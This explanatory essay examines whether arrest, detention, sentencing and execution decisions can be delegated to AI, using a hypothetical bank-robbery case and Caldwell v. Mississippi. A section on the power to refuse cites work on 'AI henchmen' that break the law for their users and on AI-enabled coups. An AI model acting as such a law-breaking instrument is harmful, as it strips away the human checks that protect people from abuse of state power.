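# Which coercive decisions must stay with humans: constitutional limits on delegating arrest, sentencing and capital punishment to AI

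## The decisions in question and what it means to delegate them

A coercive decision is one by which the state uses force against a person or authorises someone to use it, such as an arrest, pretrial detention, a prison sentence or an execution. Officials have always made these decisions with help from other people's work, such as an informant's tip or a psychiatrist's report. Police forces and courts now also use software, some of it simple statistics and some of it built on language models. The constitutional question is whether some coercive decisions should be reserved decisions, which the law allows only a human to make, and whether that reservation belongs in a constitution or in ordinary legislation. France has restricted machine judgment in its courts since 1978, Virginia passed a statute on criminal justice decisions in 2025, and Greece has a proposed constitutional amendment.

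### One case from suspicion to execution

Suppose a robber shoots a teller dead in an Ohio bank, and investigators suspect a man named Walter Dunn. This example follows the procedure of the US federal courts, which can try Dunn because the federal government insures the bank's deposits. Federal law allows a death sentence for a killing during a bank robbery. State courts, which handle most American prosecutions, follow broadly the same order, though some steps differ.

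At the start, only the investigators make decisions. They need little reason to take an interest in Dunn, and no judge has to approve it. They can already use several kinds of software. A facial recognition program compares a still from the bank's camera with a database of photographs and returns the closest faces, which may all belong to the wrong people. Licence plate readers record which cars passed the bank. Other programs search old files for similar robberies or rank possible suspects. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a catalogue from the research organisation RAND, classes these last programs as aids to investigative reasoning, separate from enforcement and judging.

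The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest. According to *Probable Cause To Arrest*, a survey of the fifty states' wording, the typical definition requires officers to know of facts that rest on reasonably trustworthy information and would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the suspect has committed or is committing an offence. This standard is much lower than proof. The agents can ask a magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of a federal case, for a warrant, the official authorisation for an arrest or a search. One of them swears to the facts in an affidavit, and the magistrate decides whether they amount to probable cause, as EBSCO's *Arrest warrants* explains. If the agents meet Dunn in the street, they may arrest him without a warrant, but they still need probable cause, and a judge must then review it promptly, generally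 within 48 hours.

Software can now write part of the record on which an affidavit is based. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, turns body camera recordings into draft police reports. Axon advertises that it halves the time a report takes, according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, 2026). In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing a program of this type, one draft described an officer turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but a wrong word in a witness's account is easier to miss. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, has warned police agencies by email about disclosing AI use in their written narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026).

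Dunn appears before a magistrate judge, typically within hours of the arrest, and the judge explains the charges and his rights. The prosecutor asks to keep him in jail until trial, and a detention hearing follows about three days later. A pretrial services officer interviews Dunn and his family and recommends release or detention, but the recommendation does not bind the judge. The Bail Reform Act normally requires release unless the judge finds that Dunn would endanger others or would not come back to court. But because the robber carried a gun, the judge starts from a presumption that Dunn should stay in jail, which Dunn may try to rebut with evidence. Software can add a risk score, which estimates from data on similar people how likely he is to reoffend or miss court. It can also process the case file, as in a Nigerian project described in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*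 (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the United Nations on judicial independence. In that project, prosecutors scan a paper case file and a program drafts a legal opinion to help them assess pretrial release.

A federal prosecutor chooses the charges, and a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens decides whether the evidence supports them. At least twelve must find probable cause. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, only prosecutors present evidence to a grand jury, and neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is in the room. Some states skip this step, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process*. Under Justice Department policy, the Attorney General decides separately whether to seek the death penalty. Programs can sort and summarise the evidence for prosecutors. Warren and colleagues describe legal tools that compare cases and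 make recommendations, some in use and some still being explored.

Nearly 90 percent of federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea. The judge must then be satisfied that the plea is voluntary and legally appropriate. If Dunn goes to trial instead, all twelve jurors must agree that he is guilty. Jurors encounter software mostly as evidence, such as the output of a program that compares DNA profiles. According to Satterthwaite, American courts have admitted evidence from the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter in 200 criminal cases. Judges use AI to search for precedents, summarise submissions and draft routine orders. Estonia's courts have two AI tools for everyday work, and neither makes judicial decisions, according to Amnesty International (2025).

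Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes a person's life, liberty or property, applies at every stage. It binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth. At a minimum, Dunn must learn what the accusation is and have a chance to answer it before someone neutral.

The sentencer is the judge or jury that fixes the punishment. In an ordinary federal case this is the judge, who works from a probation officer's report and the Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend a range of months in prison. In a capital case such as Dunn's, the jury usually sits for a second hearing, and the judge must impose death if all twelve jurors vote for it but cannot otherwise. States vary, and Nebraska leaves the final choice to a panel of three judges. Risk scores appear at sentencing as well as at detention hearings.

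Once Dunn's appeals have failed, the President can still pardon him or commute his sentence to a prison term. In a state case that power belongs to the governor, a board or both together. Clemency has no standard of proof, and the President need not give reasons. If the President does not grant clemency, the Bureau of Prisons sets a date and a US marshal supervises the execution. Software has no established role in clemency or execution, although a language model could summarise a clemency petition as readily as a legal brief.

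### Four degrees of machine involvement

At each of these steps a human signs, votes or gives an order. How much of the deciding that person does can vary a great deal. Suppose that the court in Dunn's case buys a program to help with detention hearings. It could work in any of four ways:

1. The program supplies information. It lists Dunn's earlier convictions and missed court dates, and the judge draws the conclusion.
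2. The program recommends. Its output is that Dunn should stay in jail, and the judge accepts or rejects this.
3. The program decides unless a human objects. Its detention order takes effect at five o'clock if the judge has not stepped in by then.
4. The program decides alone. It issues the order, and nobody reviews the order before it takes effect.

The Bail Reform Act requires a judge to decide, so only the first two arrangements would be lawful in a federal detention hearing today. Warren and colleagues use a coarser scale of three levels: decision support, human review required, and full automation. At their middle level, a person has to approve the output before anything happens. If a judge never opens the file, no detention is ordered when the judge's approval is required, but Dunn stays in jail when the judge may only object.

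A decision is delegated to a system when the system's output settles it. This is clear when the system decides alone, or when its decision stands unless someone objects. It can also happen when the system only makes a recommendation, if the human who signs the decision does not judge the case. A decision without meaningful human involvement is a solely automated decision, even if a human signs it.

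A judge's signature is therefore poor evidence of how much the judge decided. The order looks the same whether the judge spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. Federal sentencing is an older example that doesn't involve AI. From 1987, the Sentencing Guidelines largely bound judges to the range they produced, until the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in 2005. Judges signed the sentences throughout, though they had much more freedom to choose them after the change.

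The rate of agreement does not help much either. A judge who follows the program in 98 cases out of 100 may have considered each case and agreed, or may have stopped checking. Telling which requires knowing how long the judge had, whether the judge saw the underlying evidence, and whether disagreeing had consequences for the judge. Satterthwaite mentions the risk of reprisals against judges who depart from a system's recommendation.

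People may stop looking because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This can happen without bad faith, and a busy official may not notice it. Checking can also be difficult. A judge cannot easily find out whether flawed data shaped a score, and a judge who repeats all of the program's work loses the time it was supposed to save. Satterthwaite adds that in practice it is very hard to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that interfere in their decisions. For example, a summary of the evidence may affect whether Dunn goes home if it leaves out his alibi, even though it makes no recommendation.

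### Where the law can place a limit

A government that wants a human to decide Dunn's detention can require this in an agency's policy, a court rule, a statute or the constitution, and his case has already involved all four.

| Kind of rule | Example from Dunn's case | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | The Attorney General decides whether to seek death | The head of the agency, at any time | The agency, through its own discipline; a defendant can seldom rely on the policy in court |
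| Court rule | Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure: Dunn must see a judge "without unnecessary delay" | The Supreme Court, unless Congress objects | Judges, in the cases before them |
| Statute | The Bail Reform Act sets the test for detention | Congress, by majority vote with the President's signature, or by two thirds of each house over a veto | Courts, against officials who break it |
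| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment: no warrant without probable cause | In the usual procedure, two thirds of each house of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states | Courts, which can also strike down statutes and policies that conflict with it |

A statute that reserves detention decisions to human judges binds the police and the courts, but a later majority in Congress that wants faster hearings or a smaller budget can repeal it. Entrenchment means placing the rule in a constitution so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. This also makes a badly worded rule harder to correct. How much harder depends on the country, since each sets its own procedure for amendment.

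Constitutional text is usually short, and courts supply much of its practical meaning. The Fourth Amendment, for example, requires probable cause without defining it. A standard definition, quoted in EBSCO's *Probable cause*, comes from the 1949 Supreme Court case *Brinegar v. United States*. Judges can therefore widen or narrow a constitutional limit over time without a change to the text. Most limits in the US Constitution bind the government but not private companies. A clause that reserved arrests to humans would bind a police department that relies on an AI program, but would affect the company that sells the program only indirectly.

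Courts also have to wait for someone to bring a case. Police may find a suspect through facial recognition and then have a witness pick the same face from an ordinary photo lineup, and at trial the prosecution may rely on the witness alone. The facial recognition search then never appears in the court's record, as Satterthwaite points out, and a defendant who does not know about the search cannot challenge it.

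## The argument from moral responsibility and its critics

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed when people confided in it. The book recalls that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but he thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept, because its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He also argued, more modestly, that people should not yet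 give computers work that needs wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make them wise. Better machines could answer this second objection but not the first, if the first is sound. Philosophers have since tried to say more exactly what is wrong with a correct decision from a machine.

Fifty years later, Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting on AI that certain decisions must never be delegated (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 30 October 2026). He mentioned people who may count as no more than a piece of data once their names go on a list of suspects or into a border control database. Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, he said, must always remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human control. He also warned against giving AI systems legal personality, which could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to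 confront a faceless entity.

The ban on delegation and the demand for control are not quite the same requirement. A judge who may cancel a program's detention order before a deadline has some control over it, perhaps effective control if the judge is well informed and has enough time, but the arrangement still delegates the decision to the program. The address does not settle whether such control would be enough. In Catholic teaching the question hardly arises for executions, because the Church has rejected the death penalty altogether since 2018.

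### The argument in three steps

The argument from moral responsibility runs as follows:

1. Only someone who can answer for certain decisions may make them.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
3. So a machine may not make those decisions.

Answering for a decision means giving reasons to the people it affects and taking the blame if it was wrong. A language model can already produce reasons, so step 2 depends mainly on blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) defends step 2 by looking at resentment. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you but not a cat that bites you, because the cat does not grasp moral reasons. A computer could store the fact that killing is wrong, but Alrawashdeh thinks it could not understand the full weight of that fact unless it were conscious and could suffer. The critics discussed below mostly dispute step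 1 rather than step 2.

Step 1 requires whoever makes a decision to be the one who answers for it. If it required only that somebody can answer, the argument would fail, because the officials who install a sentencing program could answer for what it does. Alrawashdeh's position is close to this weaker version. The essay separates original decisions, such as those a sport's governing body makes when it writes the rules, from derivative ones, such as a referee's. Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply laws that others have made, and holds that a computer may make derivative decisions if they trace back to a person who accepts responsibility for them.

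An argument that began from responsibility thus allows computers to be judges. The classification fits sentencing badly, though. Federal law allows any prison term up to twenty years for an ordinary bank robbery, and a judge who picks a number from that range does much more than a referee who calls a foul. Still, anyone who wants a human judge has to explain why the person who answers for a decision must also decide the individual case, and philosophers and lawyers have offered several explanations.

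### Punishment as condemnation

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that a prison sentence differs from a penalty such as a parking ticket because it also expresses condemnation. A community uses punishment to declare that it does not accept what the offender did. If it did nothing, the victim might conclude that the wrong did not matter. A longer sentence also signals that the wrong was worse.

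On this view, a sentence must express a person's judgment about how strongly to condemn the offender. Suppose the judge who sentences Walter Dunn for bank robbery always copies the prison term from a program that is as good at sentencing as any judge. The judge is responsible for relying on the program and can defend that choice. But if Dunn gets eighteen years and another robber gets twelve, the judge has no view about why Dunn's crime was worse, because the judge never compared the two crimes. Dunn gets the longer sentence even though nobody in the courtroom has condemned him more than the other robber.

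One remedy is to require the judge to weigh the program's advice before adopting it, but automation bias may defeat that rule in practice. Another is to let the condemnation happen earlier, when the program is designed. If a public agency's staff design the program and set it to treat attacks on bank tellers severely, they express the community's view of such attacks much as a judge does. On this view, people with standing to speak for the community must control the sentences, a condition called meaningful public control. A private company lacks that standing unless the state specifies the program so closely that the company only carries out public choices. A program that learned its own weights from old cases might fail the condition even inside a government agency, since nobody chose the weights and perhaps nobody can explain them.

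The appeal to condemnation therefore supports human judges less than it first seems to. It counts against opaque or privately controlled sentencing software, but a legislature could satisfy it with a transparent program written by civil servants. Some states may also lack the standing to condemn, as the philosopher Tommie Shelby has argued about governments that share the blame for the injustices behind the crimes they punish. A defender of judges could reply that condemnation has to address a particular person for a particular act, and that the civil servants have never heard of Dunn. But that reply relies on a different idea, which is what the state owes Dunn.

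### Respect and the weight of deciding

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing grave decisions to AI can wrong people even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The argument uses Stephen Darwall's notion of recognition respect, which people are owed simply as persons, whatever they have achieved or done. Someone facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who understands what it will do to that life and endorses it for this particular defendant. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and a judge who reads out a program's result does not do it.

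This objection applies even when the decision is right, unlike a complaint about mistakes. The duty comes from the judge's role, as a doctor's duty to a patient does. Risk scores add to the problem because they describe people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, while the defendant deserves a judgment about his own case. Officials who stop making hard judgments may also lose the ability to make them, and citizens may stop feeling that their society's punishments are their own concern. *Artificial Intelligence and the dignity of the judiciary* (Tamez and Symons, 2026) addresses a related question, the dignity of the judge's office.

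The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that humans show more respect than machines do. A defendant in a busy court may stand before a powerful stranger who ranks him in a few minutes, airs his failings in public and perhaps dislikes him. An impersonal program would spare him that. Huq also distrusts the word "dignity", for which a 2011 survey found five different uses in Supreme Court opinions. Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and would not stop them from having one. (The same article cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, which he is not.)

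The hurried judge in this example would also fail the test of bearing the moral weight, so the example shows only that a human decision does not guarantee respect. A more serious, practical difficulty is that no court can check whether a judge felt the weight of a sentence. The law can only require conditions that make this more likely, such as a hearing, the full file and enough time. A judge who still does not feel that weight may be there mainly to absorb blame for a system that he or she only partly controls. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warns that such people become "moral crumple zones".

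### A judge who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson wanted a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines judged better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be a defendant, which makes the verdict something that equals do to one another as part of governing themselves. A program can't change places with a defendant because it has no liberty to lose, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when it has robot defendants.

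The judge and the person judged could often trade places only in theory. A federal judge is unlikely ever to face a charge of armed robbery. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot face deportation, yet few people conclude that only non-citizens should hear immigration cases. If a remote possibility is enough, it is not obvious why the person who decides the case must be the one who faces it, since the legislators who approve a sentencing program are also subject to it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a legislator votes on a rule for everybody, whereas a juror looks at one person and may think "that could have been me". This is plausible for a jury but less so for a judge who takes dozens of guilty pleas a day.

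### When nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms for which no one can fairly be blamed because a machine made the choice. We normally blame people for what they controlled and could have foreseen. A system that learns from data may behave in ways that its makers could not predict and its users could not prevent. If such a system wrongly keeps Dunn in jail, its developer may have tested it properly, the court may have bought it in good faith, and the judge may have had no part in the order.

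Critics usually reply that whoever deploys a system remains responsible for it. Alrawashdeh gives the example of a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were bad, the fault lies with the people who wrote them. In the same way, a government can apologise for its program, compensate Dunn and withdraw the program. Employers often have to pay by law for harm done by their employees, even when the employers were not careless.

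This deals well with compensation but less well with blame. The head of a court system who bought a program with a known error rate can answer for the purchase, but did not decide to jail Dunn. Alrawashdeh points out that victims may need to confront the person who wronged them. But accountability is already limited under present practice. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so Dunn could not win damages from a judge who wrongly detained him. He would at least know who made the decision and could read the judge's reasons.

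John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody and no answer is clearly right. People who face such choices may suffer lasting guilt, or persuade themselves that the choice was easy. Handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people this, with acceptable drawbacks. Sentencing can involve tragic choices, as when a single mother's children will go into care if she goes to prison.

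But punishment is a poor candidate for this kind of relief. When there are fewer kidneys than patients, somebody must go without whatever the hospital decides. By contrast, a state that finds a punishment unbearable to impose can impose a milder one, and a judge who dreads sending the mother to prison has a reason to look for an alternative. American death penalty law treats jurors' sense of responsibility as a safeguard for a similar reason.

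### A right to a better machine

Huq argues mainly against a general right to a human decision, one that would cover welfare benefits as well as bail. He reasons that people choose the data and the goal for every program now in use, so every machine decision already involves people, and the right must therefore guarantee a human judgment after the program has classified the person. He then considers four kinds of justification and finds that none supports a general right.

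Accuracy cannot justify a right to a human decision if machines make fewer errors at the tasks they suit, and Huq thinks they often do when making predictions. It would take experiments to find out how far this is true in court. The chance to give reasons to a human looks like a more promising basis for the right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and no one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that review helped Taylor, but says that reviewers can also overturn correct results and that reviewing single cases takes time away from testing and repairing the program for everyone. He adds that a mistake alone does not prove an injustice, since criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions.

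He is also unconvinced by the claim that state action must be reasoned and must treat people as individuals. The Supreme Court rejects most appeals without explanation, and a program's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. He doubts that individuals invoking a right one case at a time could correct wider effects, such as the power that governments gain from large stores of data.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 30 in 100 people with a score of 30 percent do what it predicts. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. It would push governments to audit and fix their programs.

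This has an obvious weakness for someone in a cell, because an audit that improves the program next year does not release Dunn tonight. Huq also leaves some decisions to humans. He says that machines should not make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, which excludes them from most of a criminal trial, though not from predictions about bail. He treats this as a technical limit, and in 2020 he saw no prospect that it would disappear. Language models now write moral and legal arguments with ease, so a purely technical limit has become much less secure. If the limit is moral instead, it closely resembles step 1 of the argument from responsibility. Either way, his article makes a stronger case against a right to human review of every program than against reserving a few grave decisions for humans.

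### Real judges as the standard

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends letting a program set sentences. Thomsen argues that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, and that a properly designed program would come closer than human judges do. So, other things being equal, we ought to use the program. Thomsen would have programmers write it from a theory of just punishment rather than train it on past sentences, because courts have probably punished too harshly and the program would learn to do the same. A judge would still tell the program whether, for instance, there were mitigating circumstances.

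Philosophers disagree about the right theory, so the program could combine several, weighted by how likely each is to be true. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent and imply prison sentences of 30, 180 and 135 days. The program would compute 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135, which is about 101 days. A fuller version would also reflect the common view that an overly long sentence is worse than an overly short one.

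Thomsen answers objections about privacy, transparency and bias, largely by showing that human judges do not necessarily do better, but does not consider objections based on condemnation or respect. Defenders of those objections would say that other things are not equal, because a prisoner could have a complaint about how the court arrived at a sentence of 101 days even if that length were exactly right.

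According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a book edited by Ryberg and Roberts, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao wants to compare computers with the existing system, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. The chapter replies that we cannot call a change an improvement without some idea of what we are trying to improve. A program that makes sentences more uniform improves sentencing if uniformity is the aim, but may make it worse if the aim is to fit the sentence to the person. Chiao's demand is still useful because it keeps defenders of human judgment from comparing a real program with an ideal judge.

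### The power to refuse

Thomsen ends with a political doubt about automated sentencing. In many countries politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges use their discretion to soften the result. A sentencing program written under the same political pressure would impose harsh sentences without a judge to soften them. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory but still something we ought not to try.

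This is a mild version of the argument from refusal, which is that a ruler needs many people to arrest, jail and execute others, and any of them can refuse. If obedient machines replace them, the ruler no longer has to worry about refusal. The argument does not depend on humans weighing evidence better than machines, or even on their taking the blame afterwards.

Robert Cover, a Yale law professor, argued in his 1986 essay "Violence and the Word" that a judge who passes sentence does more than interpret a text, because guards will then take the prisoner away, by force if necessary. The judge's words have this effect only because other people act on them. Cover was explaining how courts organise violence, not encouraging disobedience, but it follows that a sentence has no effect if nobody will carry it out. In February 2006, California called off the execution of Michael Morales after two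 anaesthesiologists refused to take part and the state could not find a willing replacement.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues apply the point to AI in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which warns of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they serve. A human subordinate may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an AI agent will refuse only if someone has designed it to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that a leader with loyal AI systems would need far fewer of them. Human officials also slow a government down even when they refuse nothing, because each can handle only so many cases. Huq accepts that a human role slows the state in this way, and says that the value of the delay depends on what the state is doing.

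History gives only modest support to the hope that officials will refuse. Cover's earlier book, *Justice Accused* (1975), describes American judges who opposed slavery but still sent fugitives back to their owners because they thought the law required it. Refusal can also serve injustice, as when all-white juries in the segregated South acquitted white men who had killed Black people. Still, refusal can work as a check even when most people comply. A few refusals at the right moment can stop an execution or a coup, and a ruler who fears them may not give the order.

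Machines could also refuse orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it, and such an agent might be more dependable than a frightened constable. But the Fugitive Slave Act was the law, so a law-following machine would presumably have enforced it. A government that controls the software might also remove the machine's ability to refuse with an update, whereas it would have to persuade or replace human officers one by one. Huq suggests that a political system can build in the capacity to reconsider somewhere other than in the individual decision. This works for bad rules, which a legislature can repeal, but it helps less when the people giving the orders also control the legislature.

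### Better judgment and the case of arrest

Suppose a program judged cases better than people by any reasonable test, with fewer innocent people in jail and no racial bias. Arguments from human accuracy would then favour the program. The responsibility gap would shrink along with the number of mistakes, though the remaining victims would still have nobody to blame. The arguments from respect and role reversal would still apply in full, because their defenders designed both for a machine that gets the answer right. The argument from condemnation would remain mainly as a demand for public control of the program.

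The argument from refusal would also still hold, and might become more urgent. A program could assess evidence perfectly and still serve whoever controls it. Once it had replaced the police and the judges, few trained people might be left to take over from it.

A reason for requiring human judges can withstand criticism and still be outweighed. If the program halved the number of people wrongly detained, insisting on human judges would leave more people wrongly jailed for the sake of respect or a check that might never operate. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered. The harm from insisting on humans is easier to accept for a handful of death sentences than for millions of bail decisions.

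Several of these reasons apply poorly to arrest. The officer who arrests Dunn does not condemn him, since the law presumes him innocent and probable cause is a judgment about evidence. Susienka's argument concerns people in established roles, such as judge and defendant, and decisions that leave time to think. A magistrate reviewing a warrant application fits that description fairly well, but a patrol officer who must decide quickly may not, even though liberty is one of the interests Susienka most wants to protect. Role reversal applies more easily, because the police can arrest officers and magistrates too. The demand for someone to blame also applies, since an arrest can leave a person injured or out of a job before any court looks at the evidence.

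The argument for keeping coercive decisions with humans because they can refuse applies most fully to arrest. A government that wants to jail its opponents must first find someone to seize them. A constitution that reserved punishment to humans only because punishment condemns would leave the police free to delegate arrests, which do not condemn. Preventing that would require a further reason, such as the value of keeping an officer who can refuse.

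## Death sentences and the rule in Caldwell v. Mississippi

In American death penalty cases, unlike most other criminal cases, it matters legally whether the people who decide the punishment feel responsible for it. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because a prosecutor had told jurors that other people would review their decision. An AI recommendation could affect a jury in much the same way, by making jurors feel less responsible for the sentence.

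### What the prosecutor said

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a small grocery store while robbing it. A Mississippi jury convicted him of capital murder and then heard further evidence before choosing between death and life in prison. His lawyers described his youth, family background and poverty, and asked for mercy. They told the jurors that his life rested in their hands and that this was "an awesome responsibility".

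The prosecutor called this argument unfair, saying the defence lawyers wanted the jurors to think they were going to kill Caldwell, although the lawyers knew "that your decision is not the final decision". When the defence objected, the trial judge answered that the jurors ought to know about the review. The prosecutor then repeated that the state supreme court would review their decision automatically. The jurors sentenced Caldwell to death.

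The state supreme court automatically reviewed death sentences, but it presumed that juries had chosen correctly and did not consider mercy, as four of its own justices pointed out in Caldwell's case. Jurors who left the question of mercy to that court were therefore leaving it to judges who would not consider it. The court divided four to four over Caldwell's sentence, which let it stand.

### Why the Supreme Court set the sentence aside

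By five votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a death sentence is invalid if the sentencer "has been led to believe" that the responsibility for choosing death lies elsewhere. It relied on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments and which the Court reads as requiring special reliability in death sentences. Earlier cases had let juries choose between life and death with few constraints. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Court could accept this only because it assumed that jurors would feel the gravity of the choice. A prosecutor who persuades jurors not to feel it removes the reason for trusting them with the choice.

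Marshall gave four reasons why such jurors might lean towards death:

1. Appeal judges work from a written record. They never see the defendant or the witnesses, so they cannot make up for a jury that did not weigh mercy itself.
2. Jurors who think death too harsh may vote for it anyway, to express outrage, if they expect a higher court to correct them.
3. An appeal court can undo a death sentence but cannot turn a life sentence into death. Jurors who want someone else to decide can therefore arrange it only by voting for death.
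4. The choice is painful and the law gives little guidance, so jurors may be glad to hear that the state's most senior judges will make it. Those who favour death can also use the review to win over reluctant colleagues.

The result could be an execution that nobody had judged to be right, because the jury left the decision to the appeals court and the appeals court deferred to the jury. This closely resembles a responsibility gap, although only humans took part.

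Susienka's argument about respect applies to a death sentence that nobody weighed, even if the sentence is correct, whereas Marshall objected because jurors who do not feel responsible are more likely to get it wrong. A program that made fewer mistakes would in principle meet Marshall's objection, but nobody can count the mistakes. A court can find out whether a person it released on bail came back for trial, but no later event would show whether a man deserved to die. The opinion itself describes the sentencer's judgment as often highly subjective.

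Jurors also may not feel the responsibility that the Court assumes they feel. Researchers from the Capital Jury Project interviewed more than a thousand people who had served on capital juries. Most placed the main responsibility for the sentence on the defendant or the law, and few placed it on themselves. Some may have adopted this view only afterwards, because it made the verdict easier to live with.

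### How later cases narrowed the rule

Marshall needed Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's vote for his majority, and her view, which later cases followed, was narrower than his. She objected to the prosecutor's remarks because they were inaccurate and misleading, but saw nothing wrong with giving jurors accurate information about what happens after they vote.

In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989), a Florida judge had told prospective jurors that the sentence would be on his conscience, not theirs, since Florida juries then only advised the judge. The Supreme Court ruled against the prisoner, mainly because he had raised the point too late. It added that a prisoner who relies on *Caldwell* must show that the remarks misstated the jury's role under local law.

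*Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994) is closer to the case of an AI recommendation. Prosecutors told the jury that another jury had already sentenced John Romano to death for a different murder. His lawyers argued that this would make the jurors feel less responsible, since he was going to die whatever they did. Five of the nine justices upheld the sentence because nobody had misled the jurors about their own task and the information was true when they heard it, though an appeal court later overturned the earlier conviction. After *Romano*, a defendant who relies on *Caldwell* must show that someone misled the jurors about their role, not just that something made them feel less responsible.

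### A jury that sees an AI recommendation

Suppose that a jury has convicted Walter Dunn of the bank killing. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecutor shows the jurors a recommendation of death from a program that has processed the whole trial record. The example is hypothetical. No publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 involved an AI system recommending or deciding a death sentence.

Dunn's lawyers would first have to show that the state was responsible for the suggestion, which is easy here because the prosecutor made it. If a juror had instead asked a chatbot at home, the judge would apply the ordinary ban on outside evidence.

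If the prosecutor tells the jurors that a court will run the program again to catch any mistake, and no court will, the state has misdescribed their role, and the death sentence would probably be overturned even under the narrowed rule. If the prosecutor instead tells them, accurately, that the program only advises and that they alone decide, the rule probably does not help Dunn. The jurors in Romano knew that another jury had already sentenced the same man to death, and the Court still trusted them to judge for themselves.

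Now suppose Congress had passed a law under which the recommendation stands unless all twelve jurors reject it. A prosecutor could then tell the jurors that they share the decision with a program, and under the test in *Dugger* that would accurately describe their role. The rule in *Caldwell* against misleading jurors about their responsibility does not by itself stop a legislature from openly taking that responsibility away.

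Marshall's four reasons apply unevenly to a program that only advises. Jurors who vote for death out of outrage do so because they expect a later correction, and a recommendation made before the vote gives them no reason to expect one. A program might also recommend life, which would push the jury away from death, though prosecutors would presumably show juries only the recommendations they liked unless a judge made them disclose the rest. Marshall's concern that jurors may want relief from a painful choice applies almost unchanged. An unsure juror can treat the program as an expert with thousands of cases behind it, and eleven jurors who want death can tell the twelfth that the program also recommends it.

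Dunn could also argue that the recommendation made the hearing unfair, whatever the jurors thought about their own role. *State v. Horcasitas*, a manslaughter case, would give him some support. As Brown (2026) describes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, the victim's family showed the sentencing judge an AI video in which the dead man appeared to forgive the man who shot him. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that this use of AI was believed to be a first in American courts. The judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and imposed ten and a half years. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing. The court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on the video.

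Everyone in the Arizona courtroom knew that the video was artificial, but the appeal judges held that this did not cure the problem. They objected that the video presented a sister's imagined words as the victim's own. A recommendation of death does not attribute words to anyone, so the ruling does not settle Dunn's case. But it suggests that a warning label may not be enough once a sentencer has relied on the material.

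### Individual judgment and the jury's findings

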